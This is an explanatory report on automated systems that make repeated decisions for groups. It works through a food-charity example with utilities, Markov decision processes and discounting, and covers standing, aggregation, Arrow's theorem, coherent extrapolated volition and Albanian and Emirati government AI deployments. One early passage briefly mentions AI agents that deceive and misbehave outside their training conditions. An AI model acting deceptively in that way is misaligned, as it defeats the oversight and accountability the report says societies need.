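# Automated systems that choose for groups over time: whose preferences should they serve?

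## What are these systems, and why build them?

Automated systems that choose for groups over time are computer programs that make repeated decisions for many people who disagree about what to choose. One such program might rank patients each time a donor kidney becomes available, and another might select which pantry should get a food charity's surplus each week. The study of these systems draws on two bodies of theory. Social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy, is about how to reach one decision from a group's differing preferences. The theory of sequential decisions, which also underlies much of machine learning, deals with how to act well when each step changes what is possible later. In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) argued that automated systems were starting to make enough choices for groups that the two theories needed to be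 combined.

Engineers call an AI system aligned when it behaves as the people it serves intend. For a system that serves a group, this definition is incomplete until someone specifies whose intentions count and what should happen when those intentions differ.

### What counts as such a system

These systems have three defining features. First, each decision applies to the whole affected population, meaning everyone whose life the decisions change, whether or not they use or own the system. When one patient gets a kidney, the others on the list do not, and they can't turn to another allocator. Second, a machine's rule, which people may have written or a program may have learned from data, determines the outcome in each case unless somebody intervenes. Third, the decisions recur and have lasting effects. A patient who misses out today may be sicker when the next kidney arrives. A food pantry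 that gets nothing for two months loses its volunteers, so the program's earlier choices narrow its later options.

A personal assistant that books flights falls outside this description because it serves one user, who can correct it or stop using it. A chatbot with millions of users is harder to classify. Each conversation serves one person, but the company trains a single set of behaviours for everyone, and that choice binds a large and divided population.

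Tools that only count votes are not systems of this kind either. The volunteers who build Debian, a free operating system, use an elaborate voting rule to decide matters ranging from the logo to new features. The software that tallies their ballots reports the result of each vote. It has no model of how adding one feature will change what the developers want next, and it pursues no goal across the series of votes.

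This report uses kidney allocation and the food charity as examples throughout, along with a more ambitious, hypothetical one. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, imagine an agent that sets tax rates and public spending, which a parliament now does at intervals. The cases differ a good deal. Nobody can divide a kidney, and someone may die if the choice is wrong. The charity makes small, frequent decisions, so it can make up for a mistake the following week. A tax rate affects everyone in a country, and its effects appear slowly, mixed with those of other events.

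### The case for automating group decisions

Berdoz and Wattenhofer argue for their tax agent on the grounds that a parliament cannot process enough information. Its few members face more economic data than they can absorb, along with the pleas of millions of individuals. Because of this "information bottleneck", they write, governments can make only educated guesses about what is best for society, even when their members agree. An autonomous agent could take in all the data and search for the best combination of taxes and spending.

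This is plausible for data, though the two researchers offer it as motivation and do not measure how much parliaments lose to the bottleneck. Finance ministries and statistical offices already digest much of the data. A more awkward problem is that the agent faces the same bottleneck. To learn how people would judge some future condition of society, it has to ask them, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat asking everyone as unrealistic. Their agent instead asks a sample of assessors about futures predicted by an approximate model of society. The sample could be far larger than a parliament, but its members would still be answering for everyone else, and about situations that may never arise. The argument also depends on the agent being verifiably aligned. AI systems can fail badly in circumstances unlike those of their training, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that one bad action could easily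 outweigh the benefits. They add that nobody yet has a good way to hold a deceptive AI agent accountable, as a society can with a human policymaker.

Speed is another reason to build these systems. Parkes and Procaccia's main example in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* is MoveOn, an American online advocacy group that had more than five million members and only a handful of staff when they wrote. MoveOn acts on a cause very soon after choosing it, which leaves little time to consult anybody. Kidney allocation is also urgent, because a donated kidney keeps for a day or two at most and a committee could not weigh a long waiting list in that time. Speed is a much weaker reason to automate taxes. Few people suffer when a tax rate takes three months to set, and the delay gives those who would lose by it a chance to object.

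Another reason to build these systems is consistency. Officials get tired, favour friends, and treat similar applicants differently from one day to the next, while a fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the recorded facts are the same. But if the kidney program has no field for a patient's distance from the hospital, it will treat two otherwise identical patients the same even when one lives much farther away, and it will repeat that mistake with every such pair for as long as it runs. Inconsistent officials at least spread their errors across different people. A fixed rule also moves the opportunity for favouritism to the people who write and maintain it.

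The most interesting reason to build these systems, and probably the one closest to democratic ideals, is that they could respond to people between elections. Voters in most countries choose a government every few years and have limited say in between. Parkes and Procaccia point out that the priorities of MoveOn's members shift partly because of the causes the group has already campaigned on, and that its next choice of cause should reflect those shifts. A program could track them continuously.

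Parkes and Procaccia's program needs a prediction of how each kind of member will react to each campaign. They suggest that staff sort members by features such as "moderate" or "progressive" and attach a prediction to each combination, but they call this a nontrivial problem and set it aside. Someone also has to write the program's goal. One possible goal in their paper rewards the program only when it picks a cause that a majority prefers to every alternative. Another rewards it only when it picks the staff's own favourite. Both programs would track the members' preferences equally accurately, but the second would use that information to steer the members. Elections provide information about preferences, but they also let people remove those who govern them, and tracking preferences doesn't give people that power. Whether a group could legitimately hand such power to a program is a separate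 question from whether the program would be well informed.

### What governments have announced, and what decides

Albania and the United Arab Emirates have made the boldest public claims. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI-generated minister with the face and voice of an actor. Rama argued that Diella would help the government work faster and with full transparency (Fortune, 2025). He also promised that public tenders, in which firms bid for state contracts, would become "100% incorruptible". The cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, while the opposition boycotted the vote.

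Awarding tenders would meet all three conditions. It binds the bidders and the taxpayers, it recurs, and a firm that loses often enough stops bidding. But there is little sign that Diella awards them. The avatar began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online portal. Five months after the promotion, Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found that it was technically still a chatbot. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that no public evidence showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker. According to the German broadcaster DW, Rama himself is directly responsible for the virtual minister.

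As of August 2026, the plan was for Diella to "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but the government had not fully explained how, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The investigation continues, and the tenders in question do not include Diella's own development. The case still bears on the argument from consistency, because a program that takes no bribes depends on an agency whose staff might take them. In November 2026, Diella's part in the country's new centralised purchasing system was to introduce it in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama has since promised a second virtual assistant for the system,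 "Gjoni", as 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported.

The Emirati programme is much larger. In April 2026 the government announced that half of its sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years, meaning programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* states the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will judge ministers and directors general partly by how fast they adopt it, which gives officials a reason to report a lot of adoption. There is little public information about what is actually running. The newsletter Middle East AI News counted four working agents in May. From June, 50 federal bodies were to build their own in 90-day sprints, with early phases covering work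 such as tax auditing and procurement. In August the project moved on to strategy and policy under the motto "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). An AI adviser to the Cabinet followed in the autumn, as described in Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, and then FedAI, a federal platform that The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) covered in late November.

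In December a federal decree-law added limits that the April announcement had left out. People must review the decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI generates, and AI systems may not take over the roles or decision-making powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). On paper, this bars the Emirati federal government from using anything like Berdoz and Wattenhofer's tax agent.

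How far a requirement for human review prevents automated decisions in practice depends on how the review is done. An official who gets three recommendations a week and has time to study them is making the decisions. An official who gets four hundred a day, and whose superiors reward speed, will approve nearly all of them, so the program effectively makes the decisions. Data on how often reviewers overturn the program, and whether they do so in the right cases, would help to show which is happening. Without such data, outsiders can't tell who decides from the word "autonomous" in an announcement or "human review" in a statute.

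### Serving one person and serving many

Suppose a travel assistant books a night flight for someone who hates night flights. The assistant got a fact about its user wrong, and the designer can tell from the user's complaint which way to correct it. The user is the assistant's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it should act. The user's wishes may be muddled, but they all belong to one person, who can sort them out.

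Now suppose the food charity's program sends a van on a long route to a remote pantry. The driver complains about the distance, and a family at the other end asks for more deliveries. Neither has made a mistake. They want different things, and even complete information about both would not settle what the program should do. Somebody has to decide who has standing, meaning whose preferences or interests enter the system's objective at all, and then how much a tired driver counts against a hungry family.

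Serving a group creates other problems too. A pantry manager who learns that the program responds to reported need has a reason to exaggerate, whereas a lone user gains nothing by misleading their own assistant. A program can also earn a high average score for years by pleasing most people while failing the same few every time.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer observe that with most current methods for aligning AI, developers test a finished model and consider it aligned until they find misbehaviour. The two researchers think this is too weak for decisions about a whole society, which would not trust a human policymaker with hidden motives and no track record either. They want a definition of alignment that someone can write down and check in advance. Nearly all researchers in this field want the same, though their definitions may differ, and their work relies on a few concepts.

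### The basic concepts, worked through on the food charity

Say the charity receives one large load of food a week and chooses between two pantries, one near the depot and one far away. The choice affects three people. Ana uses the near pantry, Ben uses the far one, and Carla drives the van.

A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. The economist Gerard Debreu proved that such a function exists whenever the person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Complete means that for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuous means roughly that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers any outcome close enough to A over B. The invented utilities below cover a week when the load goes to the near pantry, a week when it goes to the far pantry, and a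 week when it goes to the near pantry after the far pantry has shut and its users have joined the near queue.

| | Near | Far | Near, with the far pantry shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Carla | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The three people's rows form a preference profile, the list of every group member's preferences at one moment. Parkes and Procaccia build their profiles from rankings alone, while Kulkarni and Neth use numbers, as here. A social welfare function turns the profile into a ranking or score for the group. For the same profile, a function that adds up the utilities favors the near delivery this week by 15 to 14, while one that uses only the worst-off person's utility favors the far delivery by 2 to 1.

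Debreu's theorem also guarantees infinitely many utility functions for each person, because any change to the numbers that keeps their order represents the same preferences. If Ben's row is multiplied by ten, it still describes his preferences correctly, but the sums become 24 for near and 95 for far, and the decision flips. A sum is therefore meaningful only if one person's units match another's. Berdoz and Wattenhofer require everyone to report on a common bounded scale, but note that this alone does not make the numbers comparable.

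So far the example covers a single week. To handle many weeks, researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice with four parts. The first two are a set of states, here "far pantry open" and "far pantry shut", and a set of actions, here sending the load near or far. The third is the probability of moving to each state, given the present state and action. The fourth is the reward, a number the system receives for an action in a state and tries to accumulate. In this example, the reward is the sum of the week's utilities. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a charity that cares which pantry went short last month has to include that in the state, or the program cannot take it into account.

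A policy is a rule that says what the system does in each state. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards each would bring, weighting later ones less. With $r_t$ for the reward $t$ weeks from now and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, a number below one, the total is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, next week's reward counts for nine tenths as much as this week's, and a delivery 22 weeks away counts for less than a tenth as much. When the reward is $r$ every week, the infinite sum is $r/(1-\gamma)$.

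Suppose that the far pantry stays open as long as it gets the weekly load, and shuts for good after the first week without one. The policy "always far" earns 14 every week, for a total of 14/0.1 = 140. The policy "always near" earns 15 in the first week and 12 every week after, for a total of 15 + 0.9 × 120 = 123. Sending the load near is better by one point in the first week but worse by 17 over the long run. Ana bears part of that loss, since her utility drops from 8 to 5 once the queue grows. If the far pantry had only an even chance of shutting after each missed week, "always near" would be worth about 125, still well below 140.

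The result depends on the discount factor, $\gamma$. "Always far" has the higher total whenever $\gamma$ is above one third. At 0.3 the totals are 20 for far and about 20.1 for near, so the program would let the far pantry close, and Ben would have no pantry next month. Berdoz and Wattenhofer include discounting because people prefer rewards sooner, and Kulkarni and Neth leave open how to choose the rate.

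Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an agent as aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected discounted social welfare, where "expected" means averaged over the odds. By that standard, with utilities added up and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the aligned program sends the van to the far pantry every week, and Carla spends every week on the long route at a utility of 2. The definition also assumes that the group's membership and everyone's utilities never change, though Carla might come to enjoy the drive, or quit. Parkes and Procaccia, and later Kulkarni and Neth, instead let people's preferences change in response to what the system chooses.

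## Whose preferences should count?

The food charity's program added up the utilities of Ana, Ben and Carla for a single week and sent the load to the near pantry, which won by 15 points to 14. If the program leaves out Carla, the driver, the far pantry wins by 12 to 9, although nobody's wishes have changed. The charity could defend leaving her out because it pays her to drive and collects the food for hungry people. It could also count its donors or Ben's small daughter, which might change the result again.

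Baum (2020) argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that any system that follows a group's views rests on three choices: standing (whose views are included), measurement (how the system learns them), and aggregation (how it combines them). Different choices give different results, so society has no single view for a machine to discover, and designers have to make all three choices before the system starts. Baum's argument is directed at designers who defer to public opinion to keep their own ethics out of the machine. Deferring reduces how much of their ethics they impose but cannot eliminate it.

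### The operator and everyone else

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

Suppose the charity's director wants to move food as cheaply as possible, and a trip to the near pantry costs £20 while a trip to the far one costs £70. A program that minimises cost sends the van to the near pantry every week. This is exactly what the director wants, so the program's direct alignment is complete. But the far pantry shuts after the first week, and the long-run total for Ana, Ben and Carla is 123 instead of 140. The charity saves £50 a week, while Ben and, later, Ana bear the loss. Economists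 call such a loss an externality, an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor received compensation.

Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. He learns that it is polarising them politically but leaves it running. The system is directly aligned, because it does what Mark wants, but it fails everyone else. In a second version, the polarisation dismays Mark, who had given the system too narrow a goal. The software and the harm are the same, but direct alignment has failed too. Better engineering would help in the second case, while the first needs a law or some other outside pressure.

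A socially aligned system may still harm some people. A firm whose AI wins customers from a rival hurts the rival, and most societies allow that. Korinek and Balwit accept that no society has a complete ranking of outcomes. They ask only that a system never contradict the rankings on which people generally agree, many of which are already recorded as rights. This makes the standard achievable but rather weak. The larger the group, the less it agrees on, so a program that serves all of humanity would face fewer constraints than one that serves a village. The standard doesn't settle which pantry should get this week's load, a question on which Ana and Ben disagree. Korinek and Balwit would include everyone affected only "to the extent that society views this as desirable", which leaves open who belongs to the society that decides.

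### Candidates for standing

The narrowest groups whose preferences could count are a system's owners and its users. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car, whose passengers gain from speed while everybody else gets the pollution. In one study Baum cites, energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. A car that learns its driving style from its passengers counts only their preferences. Counting users also favours whoever uses the system most. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned obscenities from a minority of Twitter users who kept talking to it, though many other people did not want it to.

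Citizens are a more familiar choice. Political philosophers defend a version of it as the all-subjected principle, under which people have a say if the decisions bind them. This suits kidney allocation, where one country's law governs the waiting list, but it suits the car badly because emissions cross borders. The rival all-affected principle gives a say to anyone whose life the decision changes. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from this wider group. Since nobody can question all of its members, they suggest using a representative sample, electing representatives, or letting people delegate their say to someone they trust. Until then, the human judgements used to train chatbots had mostly come from paid workers recruited through online platforms, and signing up for such work is a weak reason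 to let someone speak for everyone else.

Nearly every collective decision affects children, but they can rarely vote. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Parents can often speak for them, but less well on issues where young people as a group hold different views than older people. Baum mentions attitudes to gay and transgender people as an example. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives speak for small children and animals.

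Animals are a harder case. Robots already manage livestock on some farms, and if they learn only from the managers, they may treat the animals worse than a sympathetic farmhand would. Baum thinks that if they also learn from the animals, they might end much of the abuse or, in an extreme case, conclude that they should release the animals. But a hen has no opinion about farm policy, so people have to infer what would be good for it from its behaviour. A designer who gives animals standing therefore has reason to count interests as well as opinions.

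A system cannot observe the behaviour of people not yet born, who may vastly outnumber the living. A system that leaves them out may let the present generation use up what later ones need, but if it counts each of them equally, the living will always be outvoted. Some economists have accepted leaving future people out. Baum quotes Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 thought it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only its present members' preferences. Those members may care about their grandchildren, but they probably care less about people five hundred years away.

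### When the membership changes

A list of people with standing goes out of date, and the system's own decisions can change who is on it. Suppose Ben cannot reach the near pantry once the far one has shut, so he drops off the charity's register, and the program's score is the average utility of everyone on the register, including drivers. Sending the van to the far pantry scores about 4.7 every week. Sending it to the near one scores 5 in the first week and 5.5 after Ben leaves, the average of Ana's 5 and Carla's 6. The score rises because the person the program served worst is no longer counted. A kidney program with the same objective would also score higher whenever its sickest patient died.

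The charity can fix this by continuing to count Ben after he leaves, because Ben still exists. A government that sets child benefits also influences how many people will exist, which makes even the choice between total and average utility a moral one. A town of 20 people, each with a utility of 5, has a higher total but a lower average than a town of 10 people, each with a utility of 8.

| | 10 people at 8 | 20 people at 5 |
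|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 | 100 |
| Average | 8 | 5 |
| Total, if a life at 3 counts as neutral | 50 | 40 |

The total favours the larger town because ten more people have lives worth living. For the same reason, it would favour a thousand people at 0.1 over the ten at 8, a result the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. The average avoids this but has a stranger fault, because it can rank adding a person in agony above adding people whose lives are worth living. Adding one person at −10 to the town of ten lowers its average to about 6.4, while adding twenty people at 5 lowers it to 6.

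The last row of the table shows a difficulty that arises only when population size varies. Subtracting 3 from everyone's utility changes no decision when the population is fixed, but here it reverses which town has the higher total. If the neutral level is 2, the two towns tie. A designer who uses totals therefore has to specify how good a life must be before adding it counts as a gain, and no survey of preferences between outcomes will supply that figure.

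A third option is to count only people who will exist whatever is chosen. If the ten are among the twenty, each of them is 3 points worse off in the larger town, so this rule favors the smaller one. The rule is reasonable for next year's budget. It fails over a century, because a major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and eventually almost nobody alive would have existed whichever policy was chosen.

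People could also deliberately change who is counted. Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that a system that follows the values of everyone now alive gives people a reason to kill those whose values they oppose. Fertility policies and forced sterilisation change the population more slowly, and if AI programs ever gained standing, their owners could copy them to increase their share of the count. Baum adds that past killings already bias any count of the living, even one that includes everyone. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, and without genocide they would be a larger share of humanity.

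### Wishes, interests and values

Once the charity has decided that Ana counts, it must decide what about her to take into account. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow. Ana's order form might read "all the rice you have".

| The program follows | What Ana gets | The trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A van full of rice | People rarely mean exactly what they write |
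| Expressed intentions | Rice for the week | Intentions can be mistaken or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | The sweet biscuits she usually picks | Habit and addiction look like wanting |
| Informed preferences | What she would pick if she knew what was in the biscuits | Somebody has to guess, and informed people can still want bad things |
| Interests | A balanced box | Her interests conflict with Ben's |
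| Values | A smaller box, because she thinks families with babies should come first | Other people hold other values |

Economists often favour revealed preferences, because anyone can observe what people choose. But many utility functions fit the same choices, and people can disapprove of their own behaviour. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from this person's driving will speed, while one that asks the driver how people ought to drive will save fuel. Either way of driving could reflect the driver's real view.

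A problem that bears more heavily on groups is that people adapt to what they have. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope may come to accept deprivation. Suppose years of bad luck have taught Ben to expect little, and he rates a delivery to his pantry at 5 instead of 9. The weekly sum for going far drops from 14 to 10, the long-run total drops from 140 to 100, and the program closes his pantry after all. Ben needs the food as much as before. He loses it because he has learned to ask for less. (A system can also cause such adaptation, which is a separate problem.)

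Counting interests would protect Ben, and Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about the core of well-being, such as health, shelter and education. But theft can sometimes be in a person's interest and still be wrong, and a list of interests does not settle how to weigh Ana's against Ben's. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that draw on people's values and leave room for their wishes within limits. On this view, the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to prove one moral theory true. That is a sensible aim, but it again requires deciding which people to include.

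### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for counting informed preferences is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what a superintelligent AI should do. It starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

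Yudkowsky extends this to everyone alive. The AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish to be, and had developed together rather than separately. It should act where these improved wishes agree and hold back where they differ. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted to require less agreement for prevention than for action, though by the end of the essay he doubted whether that rule belonged in the starting design. He wrote that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anybody else, and he hoped this method would keep them from permanently imposing the morality of their own time.

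Baum objects that reflection does not reliably improve people. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully to the view that having children is wrong, which would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Baum also doubts that thinking together beats thinking alone, because group discussion often leads to errors. The first objection is weaker than it looks, since the AI would act on Benatar's conclusion only if most extrapolated people reached it too. The second is stronger, because the programmers must choose whether to simulate people reflecting alone or together, and the outcome may depend on that choice.

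A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents the idea as unsuitable for anyone's first advanced AI, partly because terms like "know more" are themselves hard to define. If people agree on not wanting to die but disagree on pizza toppings, it says the AI should keep them alive and not interfere with the toppings. When two people want different juices and the AI can bring only one, it suggests a juice that one likes and the other can tolerate, with something like a coin flip to decide who gets the one they like. This is a fair compromise, but reaching it doesn't require extrapolating anyone's volition. Ana and Ben are quarrelling over scarce food, not facts, so coherent extrapolated volition may have little to add in their case.

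### Preferences about other people's lives

Some preferences are about how other people live. Suppose a man's private way of life is worth 10 points to him, and thirty neighbours who disapprove of it would each gain half a point if he gave it up. Their gains total 15 points, so a program that adds up every preference would make him stop. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences like the neighbours' "external" and argued against counting them. Gabriel discusses the worry that counting them would restrict people's freedom, and notes that some preferences are malicious.

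A rule that excludes all external preferences would protect the man, but it would also discard Ana's wish that families with babies eat first and every parent's hopes for a child. More seriously, it would remove the concern for others that some proposals rely on to protect those without standing. Under Arbital's account, only existing humans have a say, and animals should be safe because a few people care strongly about them while hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them. Concern for distant generations protects them in the same way. If a designer excludes external preferences, animals and future people need standing of their own.

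Excluding only the hostile preferences looks like the better compromise, but it requires a moral standard that cannot come from the preferences themselves. If one neighbour calls the man's life offensive and another calls it a danger to children, somebody has to judge whether the second is making a real claim about harm.

### A vote cannot settle who votes

A vote among the affected people can't settle whose preferences should count, because the result can depend on who votes. Suppose the charity has 60 client families and 20 drivers, and holds a vote on whether drivers should have a say. The families split 35 to 25 against, and all the drivers are in favour. The proposal fails if only families vote, but passes by 45 to 35 if drivers vote too. Each group of voters would approve its own membership, and a further vote on which result to accept would raise the same question. Baum compares this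 to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with men voting for it.

Even an intelligent machine would need a starting rule about whom to consult, so handing it the question doesn't help. Yudkowsky accepted this: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He hoped that a good enough starting rule could be used to find a better one to replace it, but conceded that different starting rules might lead to different final ones.

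One reply is to start from a principle instead of a vote, and count all affected interests. This is probably the best default, since anyone who wants to leave somebody out has to justify it. But it is incomplete, because who is affected depends on which options are being considered. A third town, for example, has no stake in the choice between two pantries until someone proposes a pantry there. The principle also doesn't specify how much weight a slightly affected person should get relative to a badly affected one.

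Existing law offers a more practical starting point because it already determines who may vote, who may sue and which acts against people are forbidden. In most places, that includes killing people to change an electorate. But laws apply only within borders, and Baum notes that in an authoritarian country they may not reflect any collective choice. The history of the suffrage is mildly encouraging, because electorates that had excluded women eventually came to include them. However, this followed decades of campaigning by women, and animals and the unborn cannot campaign for themselves.

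Others would treat the question of whose preferences count as a case of moral uncertainty and give some weight to each plausible answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested imagining a parliament in which delegates for rival moral theories bargain. The bargaining depends on what happens if talks fail. Arbital's account includes a warning, credited to Thomas Cederborg, about a fallback that makes a randomly chosen member dictator. Suppose 1% of members want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the others' best outcome is good. The fallback is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary member. Because that is worse than getting nothing, the 1% can demand almost everything in return for doing no harm.

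A poll of the public also cannot replace weights on moral theories. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation, and observe that work on value alignment tends to use social aggregation to manage moral uncertainty, often without making this explicit. A poll in which 70% of people say that animals don't matter measures opinion only among people, and does not make the claim 70% likely to be true.

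*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent plan for giving the public control. Like Conitzer and colleagues, Bachmann and colleagues draw on social choice theory, but they want collective decisions throughout development, about whether to build a system at all, what data to train it on, what it should optimise and when it is fit for release. For a program that filters job applications, people might vote on the largest bias they would tolerate, and the median answer would become the limit. The paper uses "stakeholders" to mean everyone affected by the system, including the public at large, but not the company that controls it.

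Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that treating all stakeholders identically may be wrong when a system affects some far more than others, and that a system can meet this requirement trivially by ignoring everybody. They want each stakeholder's weight decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advice, and they leave to further work exactly who the stakeholders are in each setting. Whoever convenes the council will need a list to choose its members from. A city might use its register of residents, which omits people who commute in, and a company might use its customer accounts, which omit everyone who refused to sign up.

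## How can many people's preferences be combined into one objective?

Even if the charity has decided who counts and knows what each of them wants, it still needs a rule for combining those preferences into one objective. Majority voting does this well when there are two options, but runs into trouble when there are more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains the mathematician Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

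Suppose the charity has three ways to divide a month's surplus among three families. Dina, Emil and Farah speak for the families, and these are their utilities.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Emil | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Farah | 0 | 5 | 2 |

### Why rankings are not enough

Majority voting uses only the order of each person's numbers, not their sizes. Dina ranks the options C, A, B. Emil ranks them A, B, C, and Farah ranks them B, C, A. Dina and Emil both prefer A to B, Emil and Farah prefer B to C, and Farah and Dina prefer C to A. The majority therefore puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, so no option beats both of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the group votes on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B against C leads to A,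 and starting with C against A leads to B.

Other voting rules avoid cycles, so one might hope to find a better one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some comparable fault. The theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives it, concerns a finite group of people and at least three options. It states that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

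- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive, so it never contains a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
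- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever everybody else wants.

Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, even though most will never occur. Three people ranking three options can produce 2,197 combinations, counting ties. Arrow's reason was that people choose a rule before they know what preferences it will have to handle. That reason is especially strong for an automated system, because its designer writes the rule once and the system goes on using it as people's preferences change.

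The Pareto condition has no effect in the example, because no option is better than another for all three people. Critics attack independence more than any other condition. In an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and somebody proposes moving one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. A natural test of fairness is to ask whether either of them would rather have the other's basket. But swapping the baskets is another option, and under independence the rule can't use anyone's opinion of it.

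The three families can illustrate the central step of Arrow's proof. Suppose the rule lets Dina and Emil overrule Farah, so that the group prefers A to B. The group must also rank C. If it ranks C above B, Dina overrules both others, since only she prefers C to B. If it ranks B at least as high as C, then by transitivity it ranks A above C, and Emil overrules both others, since only he prefers A to C. Either way, one member of the coalition has prevailed alone, and by independence that person wins on that pair whenever the three disagree about it in the same way. The rest of the proof extends this power to every pair of options and shows that the same argument reduces a coalition to one person in a group of any size.

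Every method that uses only rankings gives up one of the conditions. The most useful approach is to give up unrestricted domain. Suppose a group is choosing a single tax rate, and everyone likes a rate less the further it is from their own ideal. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces no cycles, and the median voter's favourite wins. This helps a parliament more than a food charity, because the many ways to divide food don't fall along a single scale. Dina, Emil and Farah could each care only about their own share and still have the cyclic preferences above.

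Weakening the transitivity requirement helps less. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found that if a group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, an oligarchy holds power, and any member of it can veto a strict preference of the whole group.

Many working voting rules violate independence instead, and they often pick different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each put a different option first. One is the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Under this rule, a voter can help a favourite by moving its closest rival to the bottom of the ballot. The same dependence on other options occurs in machine learning. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, derives a link between the Borda count and direct preference optimisation, a common method for training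 chatbots on people's judgements of paired answers. Under idealised assumptions, the method favours answers according to how often they beat the others on offer. A company that shows its judges a different mix of answers is therefore using a different voting rule, probably without intending to.

### What the numbers can mean

Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen examined what happens when the rule receives utilities instead of rankings. He specified which changes to the numbers lose no information, and required the group ranking to stay the same under any such change. Similarly, converting a list of temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit loses no information and doesn't change which day was hottest.

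Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even if each person's utility is measured more precisely, as long as utilities can't be compared between people. For example, we might know that Dina's step from A to C is three quarters as large as her step from B to A, but have no way to compare her steps with Emil's. The added precision doesn't help because independence requires the rule to compare two options using only each person's numbers for those two. If everyone's unit and zero are arbitrary, Dina's 9 and 5 could as well be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0, so they show only that she prefers the first option.

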